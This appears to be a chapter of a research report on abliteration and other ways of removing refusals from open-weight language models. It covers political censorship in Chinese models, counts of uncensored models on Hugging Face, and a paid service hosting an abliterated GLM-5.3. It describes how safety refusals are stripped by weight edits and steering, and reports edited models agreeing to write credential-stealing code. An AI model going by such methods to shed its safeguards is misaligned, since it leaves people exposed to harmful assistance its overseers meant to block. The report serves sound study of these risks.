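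A filter is separate software that the provider runs around the model. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes filters at two Chinese providers, Moonshot and Z.ai. The researchers found that three of 1,024 randomly chosen opening paragraphs from Wikipedia triggered a filter. The paragraphs were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual purged as a "rightist", and a Hong Kong activist. Z.ai accepted the paragraph about the activist after the researchers deleted one sentence, which mentioned a prostitution charge he denies, so the filter may have reacted to sexual content rather than politics.

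Users who run a downloaded model themselves avoid the provider's filter without editing the weights, but restrictions trained into the weights come with every copy, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They tested ten models and found that the Chinese ones refused the same political request more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country, a difference that general caution wouldn't explain. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilize people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilization was peaceful and supported the government.

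### Lin's tests of Qwen 2

*An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (Lin, 2024) examined whether Qwen 2 was suitable for fine-tuning. Lin used GPT-4o and Claude to suggest sensitive topics, then kept about 95 questions that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 reliably refused in English. He published the questions as a dataset called deccp, with a script of the same name.

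When Lin asked the same questions in Simplified Chinese, the model refused more than 80% fewer of them. Part of this gap arose because he kept only questions that the model refused in English, which put the English refusal rate close to 100% by design. Almost any other version of the questions would have scored lower. But a small test by the China Media Project also found more evasion in English. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports that Qwen answered a question about foreign criticism of China more openly in Chinese and Danish than in English, where it used phrases typical of China's foreign ministry.

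The answers Lin received in Chinese were often worse than a refusal. In English, the model always declined to discuss the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In Chinese, it called reports of the camps a complete lie. Lin also asked about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022. The model refused to answer in English, but in Chinese it told a story about a woman who resisted an arranged marriage in the 1930s. Lin treats this as censorship, but it could also be an ordinary mistake, since small models often invent answers about events they know little about.

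Lin then abliterated the model with a modified version of Sumandora's script. The refusal rate on his questions fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and the model's overall score on MixEval, a collection of benchmarks, barely changed (from 0.4345 to 0.4285). But the English answers now resembled the Chinese ones. When he asked about the camps in English, the edited model also called them a lie. That answer is arguably worse than the refusal for a reader who knows little about Xinjiang, because the refusal at least made it obvious that the model was withholding something.

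Lin calls his code a proof of concept and says he hand-checked the questions only for this model. He reports no test of whether the edited model still refused dangerous requests. He recommends that people who dislike the official answers use models such as Dolphin, which was fine-tuned from the base version of Qwen 2. Dolphin didn't seem to have the same problem, which suggests that Alibaba's post-training caused much of it, although Lin didn't test this systematically.

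### Ko's test of Taiwan and Tiananmen

Ju-Chun Ko, a Taiwanese legislator who also teaches at National Taiwan University, examined the same problem with a more careful design. Ko compared two recent models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American company Nvidia, with abliterated copies that other people had published. The original Nemotron model rarely refused political questions.

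Each model judged 22 pairs of statements. In each of the 16 pairs about sovereignty, one statement agreed with the position of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and the other with that of the People's Republic of China. Three pairs concerned the events of 1989, and three were controls about other countries. Ko asked for a yes or no and scored each pair as

$$d = P(\text{yes to Taiwan's side}) - P(\text{yes to Beijing's side}).$$

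A score of +1 means that the model always accepts Taiwan's side and rejects Beijing's, and −1 means the reverse.

The subtraction matters because abliteration can make a model more likely to agree with any statement. In Traditional Chinese, the edited Bolt's probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60, but its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is a country also rose, from 0.22 to 0.51. The first increase alone would look like a shift toward Beijing. Ko had suspected, from a pilot with single answers, that abliteration exposes a hidden pro-Beijing view, but the full experiment didn't support this.

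Ko asked everything in English and in both Chinese scripts. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional characters, while mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia use Simplified ones. Software converted the Traditional text character by character, so the wording stayed the same. These are the average scores for the sovereignty pairs:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
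| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

Changing the script lowered Bolt's score by about half a point, while abliterating the model raised it by at most 0.06. Every model scored at least +0.92 on the control pairs in both scripts and in English, so the problem isn't a general weakness in Simplified Chinese.

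The edit changed Qwen more. Ko collected 27 answers from each model to open questions about 1989. The original refused 23 times and gave the official account the other four times, while the abliterated copy never refused. The original was about equally likely to accept that the army had fired on civilians and that it hadn't, while the edited copy clearly favored the true statement. "An inalienable part of China" and similar phrases appeared in 166 of 243 answers from the original and 115 of 243 from the edited copy.

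The edited Qwen still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. It also used official names such as "political turmoil" for the events of 1989 without attributing them to the government.

These numbers are a weak basis for generalizing because Ko tested only two pairs of models, all heavily compressed. The edited Qwen also stored 89 of its 144 changed arrays at higher precision than the original, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of abliteration. Bolt's edit was incomplete in some matrices, and the unedited version refused only once in 243 answers, so it provides little evidence about removing refusals. Ko also acknowledges that the position scored as Taiwan's side is the author's own. That affects what counts as a good score, but it can't explain why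 the same sentence gets a different answer in another script.

### Why the official position survives the edit

Abliteration removes the refusal signal but leaves the model's other associations with a subject largely intact. Suppose a question about Taiwan produces a refusal signal and, in another direction, a signal that makes the phrase "an inalienable part of China" likely. With the refusal signal removed, the model can answer, and it will most likely use that phrase. Lin's edited Qwen 2 behaved as if this had happened.

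The associations can come from pretraining. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) use the term "censorship bias" for what a model learns from state-censored text. Such a model may be less likely to express prohibited views even if nobody trained it to refuse them. Ko looked for a similar pattern in 740,000 Chinese web documents. Among those that mentioned Taiwan, 14.5% of documents in Simplified characters and 3.9% of those in Traditional characters contained terms typical of Beijing's framing. The sample wasn't either model's training data, but the difference could plausibly explain why the script alone can change an answer.

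Ko also tried to remove the script effect by adding a direction to the residual stream of the abliterated Bolt. The direction separated Traditional from Simplified prompts well, but adding it at usable strengths changed the scores by at most 0.03. The effect may depend on many learned associations rather than one signal, although a different direction or method might have worked.

A model's answer can also depend on which name is used for Taiwan. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the edited Qwen's probability of agreeing that the island is part of the People's Republic fell from 0.77 to 0.33 in Traditional Chinese and from 0.80 to 0.09 in English, but only from 0.98 to 0.80 in Simplified Chinese. The model may be repeating a familiar sentence about Taiwan more than applying a consistent view of its status.

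García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) point out in *Refusal Steering* that steering can only bring out knowledge a model already has, and the same is true of abliteration. They found that Qwen models which refused most questions about Chinese politics still contained a lot of knowledge about the subject, including several points of view. A model can therefore have the facts about 1989 and still describe them in official language, which is a different problem from lacking the facts.

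Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, reports a more encouraging result. Frank estimated a direction from 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched prompts on other subjects, then subtracted it from the activations of four models. Three then gave accurate answers. The fourth substituted wrong historical events, with a fabrication rate of 72%.

Frank's method differs from ordinary abliteration in two ways that may explain the better results. It targets political sensitivity rather than refusal in general, and it often subtracts far more than the whole component. A strength of 1 removes the component completely, but in Qwen 3 8B most refusals persisted at a strength of 2. Eliminating them took a strength of 8, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Because Frank reversed the component, and did so at one layer at a time, the results don't show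 that simply deleting the direction would produce accurate answers.

### Censorship without a refusal

Abliteration may have little to remove from some newer models. In one model family, Frank found that refusals of sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while answers moved toward the Communist Party's narrative. An evaluation that only counted refusals would have recorded this as an improvement. However, a single judge model scored the answers for narrative, and on a related task Frank found that such judges overcounted political evasion by a factor of two to three. Ko also found many refusals in a recent Qwen model.

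DeepSeek's reasoning models have another way of avoiding a subject. They normally write out their reasoning before answering, but on sensitive questions they often end this step as soon as it begins. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, call this "thought suppression". They measured it in three smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models on the outputs of its R1 model. All figures are percentages of prompts:

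| Model size | Harmful, refused | Political, refused | Harmful, reasoning skipped | Political, reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.6 | 25.0 | 2.0 | 59.8 |
| 7 billion | 23.0 | 32.4 | 5.1 | 75.3 |
| 32 billion | 25.7 | 43.6 | 2.9 | 74.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model answered about 44% of the political prompts with no reasoning and no refusal phrase. These answers often followed the government's position. Cyberey and Evans infer that the developer gave political sensitivity priority over safety. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because their political prompts came from datasets, including Lin's, that were built to provoke Chinese models.

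Skipping the reasoning doesn't seem to cause the refusals directly. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model skipped its reasoning in 96% of its refusals. But when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 other queries, it refused only three. Sensitive subjects may trigger both behaviors.

Cyberey and Evans estimated a direction for thought suppression and steered the 7-billion-parameter model away from it. The model then explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China. As the steering got stronger, its answer about Taiwan changed from upholding the One-China principle, to calling the issue complex, to recognizing Taiwan as an independent nation at the highest strength. These are selected examples, but they make it hard to say which answer, if any, was the model's uncensored one.

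### Retraining with new answers

Perplexity, an American AI search company, used further training instead of a weight edit to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1, and published the result in 2025 as *R1 1776*. According to eWeek, Perplexity said it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's bias and censorship. The training set contained about 40,000 user prompts on roughly 300 censored topics, according to the directory There's An AI For That.

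Unlike abliteration, training on example answers can teach a model facts it lacked, such as what happened in 1989, and a different way of presenting the ones it knew. The drawback, apart from the cost, is that whoever chooses the examples also chooses the new framing.

Perplexity claims that the model gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" and kept its reasoning ability. To check for censorship, the company tested it on more than 1,000 questions in several languages, and human annotators and judge models looked for evasive or overly sanitized answers. This is better than counting refusals because it can catch answers that repeat the official line. But it doesn't show that the new answers are unbiased, since a one-sided answer can be direct and unsanitized.

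Retraining a Chinese model for another purpose may leave its censorship in place. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) examined Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained and found that some still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. A company's customers could encounter these answers without knowing that the product is based on a Chinese model.

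### Whether political refusals can go alone

Someone who wants to read about Tiananmen may have no wish for a model that helps with fraud. Whether an edit can separate the two depends partly on how much political and safety refusals overlap in the residual stream. If $p$ is the political direction and $s$ the safety direction, both of length 1, removing $p$ leaves a fraction

$$\sqrt{1 - (p^{\top}s)^2}$$

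of $s$. Frank found a cosine similarity of about 0.05 between the two directions in models from three developers, so removing one would leave 99.9% of the other. In a fourth developer's model the similarity reached 0.93 in the early layers, where only 37% would remain.

These figures are weaker evidence of separate refusals than they appear. Frank estimated one direction from political and nonpolitical prompts and the other from harmful and harmless prompts, so the two may differ because the subjects differ. Both could still produce the same refusal signal in a later layer, and an edit aimed at that signal would remove both kinds of refusal. The abliterated Qwen in Ko's study is consistent with this, since a general edit also eliminated its political refusals, but Ko didn't verify how its makers had estimated the direction.

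García-Ferrero and colleagues tested the separation by measuring what the models did. They steered three Qwen models away from refusing questions about Chinese politics, then checked whether the models still refused the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Their judge model counted government-aligned narratives as refusals, so the political figures cover more than apologies. All figures are percentages:

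| Qwen model | Political, before | Political, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion, reasoning | 92.4 | 23.8 | 99 | 99 |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 81.5 | 34.7 | 98 | 78 |
| 4 billion, no reasoning | 89.1 | 32.7 | 99 | 55 |

The researchers suggest that the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while the small ones compress them together. That is plausible, but the large model also has a different architecture. Its result is the best of eight combinations of method and training data. In the other seven, it refused between 81% and 92% of the harmful requests after steering. Even the best combination lowered its score on the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro by 9.2 points.

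The method can therefore remove political refusals from at least one large model and leave most safety refusals in place, but it needs careful tuning, and the researchers applied it while the model was running. A hobbyist who uses a standard abliteration tool on a small Chinese model will probably remove both kinds of refusal.

### Free expression and the limits of compliance

The free-expression argument is stronger for removing political censorship than for unrestricted models in general, because the censored facts are public and readers outside China have no duty to follow its content rules. Ko's results for 1989 show a benefit. Before the edit, none of Qwen's 27 answers said that the army had fired on civilians. Afterwards, the model accepted that statement much more readily than its denial. Cyberey and Evans add that such methods could help a dissident reach censored material or a criminal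 write phishing messages.

People also disagree about which refusals are political. García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% on their political questions reasonable, because some of the questions could amount to incitement to insurrection. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were especially likely to refuse to help people organize. Chinese regulators may see such requests as a threat to stability, while people in a democracy may see them as ordinary politics. An editor who wants to remove only censorship has to decide whether these refusals count as censorship, but a general abliteration tool removes them without anyone deciding.

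Refusal counts can make a model look safe or neutral for the wrong reasons. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign political requests but only 18% of those critical of China. Its low overall compliance could look like good safety training when part of it is censorship. An abliterated model could look neutral simply because it answers everything.

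Users can also push a model's answers toward either side. With a four-sentence system prompt that stated Taiwan's position, Ko raised the abliterated Qwen's sovereignty scores to between +0.93 and +0.97. Ko expects a prompt stating the opposite would work as well, but didn't test one. In the abliterated Bolt, adding a direction for Taiwan's position raised the scores on new statements by 0.04 to 0.06, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11. Ko therefore recommends testing edited models with paired statements, in the script that people will use.

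## Counting abliterated models on Hugging Face

Lin and Ko each examined one or two abliterated models, but Hugging Face hosts thousands. Published counts range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mostly because people counted different things.

### The published figures

According to the NPR report on WXXI News, the hub had over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The report doesn't give a month for the earlier figure, which matters because FailSpy only coined the word in the spring of that year. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models were tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. In September, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, or NCITE (2026), a research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number of abliterated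 models at more than 5,000 and rising. None of the three sources explains how its figures were obtained.

Three studies give more detail, but they count uncensored models in general, including fine-tuned ones. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched the hub by keyword. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studies uncensored models in cybercrime. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates original models from copies that others have compressed and republished.

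| Source | Date of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | About March 2025 | Uncensored language models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match safety-related keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Uncensored originals, compressed copies and merges | 12,182 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Uncensored originals only | 3,471 |
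| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | More than 6,500 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | More than 5,000 |

Read as a single series, the table would show the number of models halving between March and July 2026. NCITE's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with NPR's, since 6,000 is also more than 5,000. NCITE may have reused an older number or applied a narrower definition.

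### What the researchers searched for

Sokhansanj searched repository names, tags and model cards for 18 terms. Some, such as "abliterat*" and "uncensored", are specific, but others, such as "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay", are much broader. A model for playing fictional characters could match even if nobody had altered its refusals, and so could a model card that mentions jailbreaks only to warn about them. He then removed duplicates and models that don't generate text, such as speech recognizers, but he didn't check each remaining repository for a safety edit.

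Sokhansanj tested 20 models that appeared modified on 50 harmful or legally restricted requests. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. GPT-5 judged the responses, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. The scoring therefore seems sound, but the 20 models were not a random sample. Sokhansanj favored large, recent models from each family, and 15 of the 20 have "abliterated" in their names. The test shows that many prominent models work as labeled, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the 8,608 models do.

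10a Labs, a security research company, found 17,727 candidate repositories by using 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and going through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of them as false matches, which shows how much an unfiltered keyword search can overcount. But nobody compared GPT-5's decisions with human labels. A 5% error rate would mean nearly 900 misclassified repositories, more than the gap between NPR's figure and Stokel-Walker's.

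*Consiglieres in the Shadow* relied less on labels. According to 10a Labs, the researchers started with a small dataset, represented the connections between models as a graph, and trained a neural network to find more uncensored models in the graph. This method can find uncensored models that aren't labeled as such, but it can also misclassify an ordinary model as modified.

### How one edit becomes ten repositories

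Suppose a hobbyist named Ana abliterates an 8-billion-parameter model and uploads it. She then adds a version in GGUF, a format for running models on home computers. A second account publishes two more GGUF versions, compressed in different ways. A third converts the model for Apple computers at three levels of precision. A fourth makes two versions for graphics cards, and a fifth uploads an unchanged backup of Ana's first upload. The hub now has ten repositories from a single abliteration.

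A search for "abliterated" finds all ten models if everyone kept the word in the name, and eight if the fourth account dropped it. 10a Labs' count of originals would ideally include only one of them. If Ana's edit didn't work, all ten models are failures, but the search still finds them.

Ten copies is high for the average edit but not for one from a popular publisher. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies of the 3,471 originals, or about 2.4 each. But other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from huihui-ai, more than nine each. Without this publisher, the average is about 1.9.

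If the 6,000 models in NPR's count had the same mix of originals, copies and merges as those in 10a Labs' data, they would represent about 1,700 separate edits. This estimate is rough because 10a Labs' data includes fine-tuned models, which people may copy more or less often than abliterated ones.

Weidmann reported about 2,000 new Heretic models in six weeks in spring 2026. In the months up to early March, 10a Labs counted only about 338 new originals per month from all methods combined. Weidmann's count may include compressed copies, or production may have accelerated after early March.

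One GGUF repository can hold the same model at several levels of compression, and these copies together add only one to a count of repositories.

### Wrong labels and missing ones

Most counts rely on how uploaders label their models, and an uploader can leave out the word "abliterated" or use it for something else. Of the 23 versions of a small Gemma model described earlier, at least four were not abliterations. Abliterlitics sorted the 23 into six groups by which parts of the model they changed, so counting versions overstates the number of methods.

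A keyword count can also include malware. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a group of repositories with code that installed password-stealing software. One of them was named to look like an uncensored Gemma 4 model.

Only 16.5% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* carried Hugging Face's "not for all audiences" label, so a count based on that label instead of the uploaders' own words would have missed about five in six.

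Stokel-Walker's July figure is much lower than 10a Labs' March figure, most likely because of missing labels. People who compress a model may not copy its tags, and 10a Labs searched for many more than three terms. Removals also explain some of the difference. The account Triangle104 had 936 compressed copies in 10a Labs' data, and all of its models later disappeared from Hugging Face. This would lower a later count by 936, even though the models the copies were made from might still be available.

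### Is abliteration now the main method?

NPR reports that NCITE found more abliterated models on Hugging Face than models whose makers removed refusals in other ways. The finding may come from a brief on censored, uncensored and abliterated models that NCITE (2026) had published by April. NCITE defines abliterated models as having no guardrails and uncensored models as less likely to refuse. Many abliterated models still refuse some requests, so the first definition describes the aim of the edit better than its results.

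10a Labs' data support the finding for recent models. In the first months of 2026, Heretic, an abliteration tool, alone accounted for 54% of new uncensored originals, so abliteration produced more of them than all other methods combined.

The answer is less certain for all originals since January 2024. Heretic's share of output since November 2025 implies about 800 models, or 24% of the total. Another 17% were labeled as abliterated but didn't name a tool, which brings the abliterated share to about 41%. Another 21% gave no sign of the method. The remaining 38% includes both fine-tuned models and models abliterated with older tools. Abliteration therefore leads among models with a known method, even if all of that 38% were fine-tuned. The 21% with no known method could reverse the order, but only if most of them were fine-tuned.

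These figures count published models, and people may not use the methods in the same proportions. 10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. The Dolphin family, best known for fine-tuning, powered 30% of them. Models from huihui-ai, the most copied publisher of abliterated models, powered 109, or about 7%. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to Ollama, a program for running models at home that offers Dolphin in its standard library.

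### The share of all models and the families they come from

*Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. The 12,182 uncensored repositories that 10a Labs counted at almost the same time would be 0.46% of that total, and the originals alone would be 0.13%. Both shares are slightly too low because 10a Labs left out anything published before 2024.

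The hub's total also includes image generators, speech recognizers and many other models that don't converse, so the share is higher among language models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models, or about 1.7%.

Most of the uncensored models derive from a few families. In Sokhansanj's data, 4,386 repositories, about half, came from Meta's Llama. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also puts Llama first, with 2,820 models, followed by Mistral with 1,158 and Qwen 2 with 553. Both Llama counts may somewhat overstate Meta's role, because the studies relied on technical information in the model files, and other developers also build on Llama's architecture.

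Qwen has since caught up with Llama. Its share of the repositories Sokhansanj counted rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, while Gemma's rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. Based on 10a Labs' percentages, Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of all uncensored repositories since 2024. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024, 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and between 43% and 51% in each quarter since.

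10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide availability. It doesn't necessarily mean that editors prefer Chinese models or are especially interested in removing political censorship. The mix also varies by publisher. Chinese models make up 61% of huihui-ai's originals, while 83% of those from MuXodious, a prolific Heretic user, are Western.

Small models are the most common. About 41% of the repositories in 10a Labs' data contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which fit on many home computers.

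### A few accounts make most of the copies

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an uncensored original, and 61% of them had published only one. The 22 most active accounts produced 31% of the originals.

Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, mradermacher, made 2,905, or 36%. It takes requests on a public page with about 3,000 discussions, and much of the work is automatic. Mostly different people edit and compress models, since only 24% of the editors also republish other models in compressed form.

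10a Labs also estimates what share of each account's models are uncensored, but these estimates are doubtful. It puts the share at 6% for RichardErkhov, although the 364 copies it counted are only 1.4% of that account's more than 26,000 models.

Sokhansanj found a similar concentration in downloads. The top five accounts received 60.6% of downloads, the top ten received 76.8%, and the top 20 received 85.8%. His abstract attributes just over 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which can't be right, because 5% of his 1,303 accounts is about 65 and the top 20 alone received 85.8%. 10a Labs repeats the 5% figure and also wrongly describes it as a share of models.

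These numbers suggest that a few accounts largely determine which edits are easy to get. They are weaker evidence that those accounts are indispensable, because someone else could compress a published model with little skill.

### Why downloads don't equal users

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of the uncensored models in his data. By comparison, Qwen 2.5 7B, a single ordinary chat model, had 38.4 million at the time. Download figures were missing for 837 of the repositories.

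Hugging Face publishes downloads per repository, not per person. If a programmer tests a model every night on a rented computer that starts out empty, that one user adds 30 downloads in 30 nights. If a small company downloads the model once and offers it to 200 customers through a chat page, the count rises by only one. Someone who gets a copy from Ollama or from a friend adds no downloads. Download counts can therefore overstate or understate the number of users, and no simple correction would fix them.

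Loose wording can make the figures more confusing. Alice, the security company cited in the NPR report, writes of "millions of open-source models recently downloaded" whose refusals no longer work. The phrase only makes sense as a count of downloads, because all of Hugging Face had fewer than three million model repositories.

Average download counts are also misleading. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but the tenth most downloaded model had 2,555,553, about 165 times as many. The top ten must therefore make up at least a seventh of all downloads. Three uncensored models in a Hugging Face listing from June 2026 ranged from about 5,000 to 437,000 downloads.

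The average also implies a total of about 179 million, four times Sokhansanj's figure, even though he counted later. The two studies evidently included different models, and a few very popular ones could account for most of the difference.

Download counts are also easy to fake. The Hacker News describes a malicious repository that imitated an OpenAI model and reached about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy. Even genuine downloads don't indicate quality, since the most popular of the 23 Gemma versions was among the most damaged.

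In Sokhansanj's data, 47.5% of the repositories were labeled as compressed models, but these received only 10.1% of the downloads. He thinks people prefer full-precision models because they are easier to modify further. Alternatively, downloads of compressed models may be spread over many interchangeable copies, while older full-precision models have had more time to accumulate theirs.

### The growth that remains after removing copies

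Every source with figures for more than one date reports growth. The best evidence is 10a Labs' count of original uncensored models, because it excludes copies and uses the same method throughout. Accounts published about 89 of these models per month from January 2024 to October 2025, and about 338 per month from then until early March 2026.

Heretic explains much of that rise, but probably not all. If 54% of the later models came from Heretic, other methods still produced about 155 per month, well above the earlier average. But that average includes the first months of 2024, before abliteration existed, and some of the 155 may be Heretic models whose makers didn't name the tool.

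The size of the increase is also uncertain because 10a Labs collected all the models at one time and sorted them by publication date, so any deleted before then are missing. Older models have had longer to be deleted, which makes the counts for the early months too low. Still, about three quarters of the older models would have to be missing to explain the whole increase.

Figures from different studies can't be joined to extend the trend. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 872 new uncensored models in March 2025, up from 42 in April 2023. 10a Labs reports between 879 and 1,077 uploads per month in early 2026, but unlike the earlier count, this includes copies. 10a Labs' data show that the production of originals rose sharply over the year between the two counts, whereas the joined figures would suggest almost no growth.

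It is also unclear whether uncensored models are becoming a larger share of the hub. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj counted made up at most 0.43% of the total in September 2025, and those 10a Labs counted made up 0.46% about six months later. The two studies' definitions differ too much for such a small gap to show a trend.

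## A paid abliterated model and the rules of hosts and lawmakers

The largest abliterated models are free to download, but few people own a computer that can run them. Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, runs such models and charges for access. On 31 August 2026 it launched one built on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released earlier that month, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

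### What Abliteration.ai sells

The company dates from 2025. An older page on its website, *Uncensored LLM API Platform*, lists its legal name as Social Keyboard, Inc. The company removed GLM-5.3's refusals by orthogonalization, the edit Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. It claims on its website that the original model's reasoning and coding strength "carry over unchanged." In tests, other abliterated models have usually scored lower than the originals on at least one benchmark, so the claim would need before-and-after scores to be convincing.

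Customers can use the model in a web browser or connect their own software to it. The company says on its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, that a program written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's service needs only a small change to use the edited model. It advertises to security testers, content moderators, machine-learning researchers and defense contractors. It also offers to generate training data in bulk, including examples that other models refuse to write. A team building a filter for abusive messages, for instance, needs thousands of such messages to train it on.

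Another product, the Policy Gateway, lets customers set rules for their own users. It can allow, refuse, rewrite or escalate a request, or remove sensitive details from it, and it records the reason in the customer's logs. In the company's examples, it refuses to help someone harass a coworker and strips patient data from a medical question. The company thus sells a way to restore some of the refusals it removes from a model. Many employers may prefer to choose their own rules, but a customer who wants to write malware can simply choose rules that allow it.

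The company's own limits are narrow. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. They can't produce images or video. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report from early September, adds that the company was working on preventing violence. In *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, Wright (2026) reports that TechCrunch found the service agreed to write code for stealing passwords from the Chrome browser and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Wright doesn't mention anyone checking whether the code or instructions would have worked.

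The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks when TechCrunch published its report. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the models they consider most capable of cyberattacks to programs such as Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, through which security workers can apply to have some of its safeguards adjusted. Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, though they can't establish what a customer intends.

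A co-founder named Devon defended the service by arguing that defenders need to "move as fast as possible" and can do so by modeling what bad actors would do. Defenders might want the service for that reason, but the need for speed doesn't explain why the company couldn't check who its customers are, since a single check at sign-up would take little time.

On 23 October the company added a cheaper model, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, that also accepts images. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites. Wright calls this the worst possible time for the launch. Attackers would certainly have found such a model useful then, but website owners also urgently needed to find and fix weaknesses.

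### What a host can control

The news article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up 160 GB, more than the 141 GB of memory on an H200 data-center GPU. A customer of a hosted service needs only a browser. For a model this large, hosting probably widens access more than another free download would.

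Hosting also restores the control that developers lose when they release a model's weights. A host can filter requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts and withdraw a model.

Abliteration.ai gives up part of this control because, by default, it doesn't store customers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects a security team that works with confidential data. The company can still filter requests as they arrive, but if someone later reports that a customer used the service to plan a crime, it will have no conversation to examine.

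Customers can also switch providers. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several providers through a single connection and switches automatically when one is unavailable. Strict rules at one host would therefore have little effect unless the others had similar ones.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, argues for legal or regulatory obligations that extend to inference providers, the companies that run models for others. Such obligations would cover Abliteration.ai even though it didn't train GLM-5.3. The article also proposes that developers test how well a model resists abliteration before they release its weights. Muhamed and colleagues' experiments showed that such a test would be informative only if it included attackers who adapt.

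### Hugging Face's policy and one removal

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. An abliterated model isn't necessarily designed for any of these. Its maker may have wanted it to write fiction, answer political questions or test a company's own network, and the edit is the same in each case.

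In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber." Other abliterated models from the same account stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users can download only after accepting certain conditions. The uploader claims this version refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other accounts advertise for offensive security also stayed up. The makers of one say it has produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types).

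Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and not the others. The removed model's name stated a purpose the policy seems to forbid, but so did the descriptions of some models that stayed, so the wording alone doesn't explain the decision. If wording decided such cases, an uploader could keep a model on the site by renaming it. Tests of what models can do would be harder to evade, but Hugging Face would have to test thousands of models, and many unedited ones can write malicious code too.

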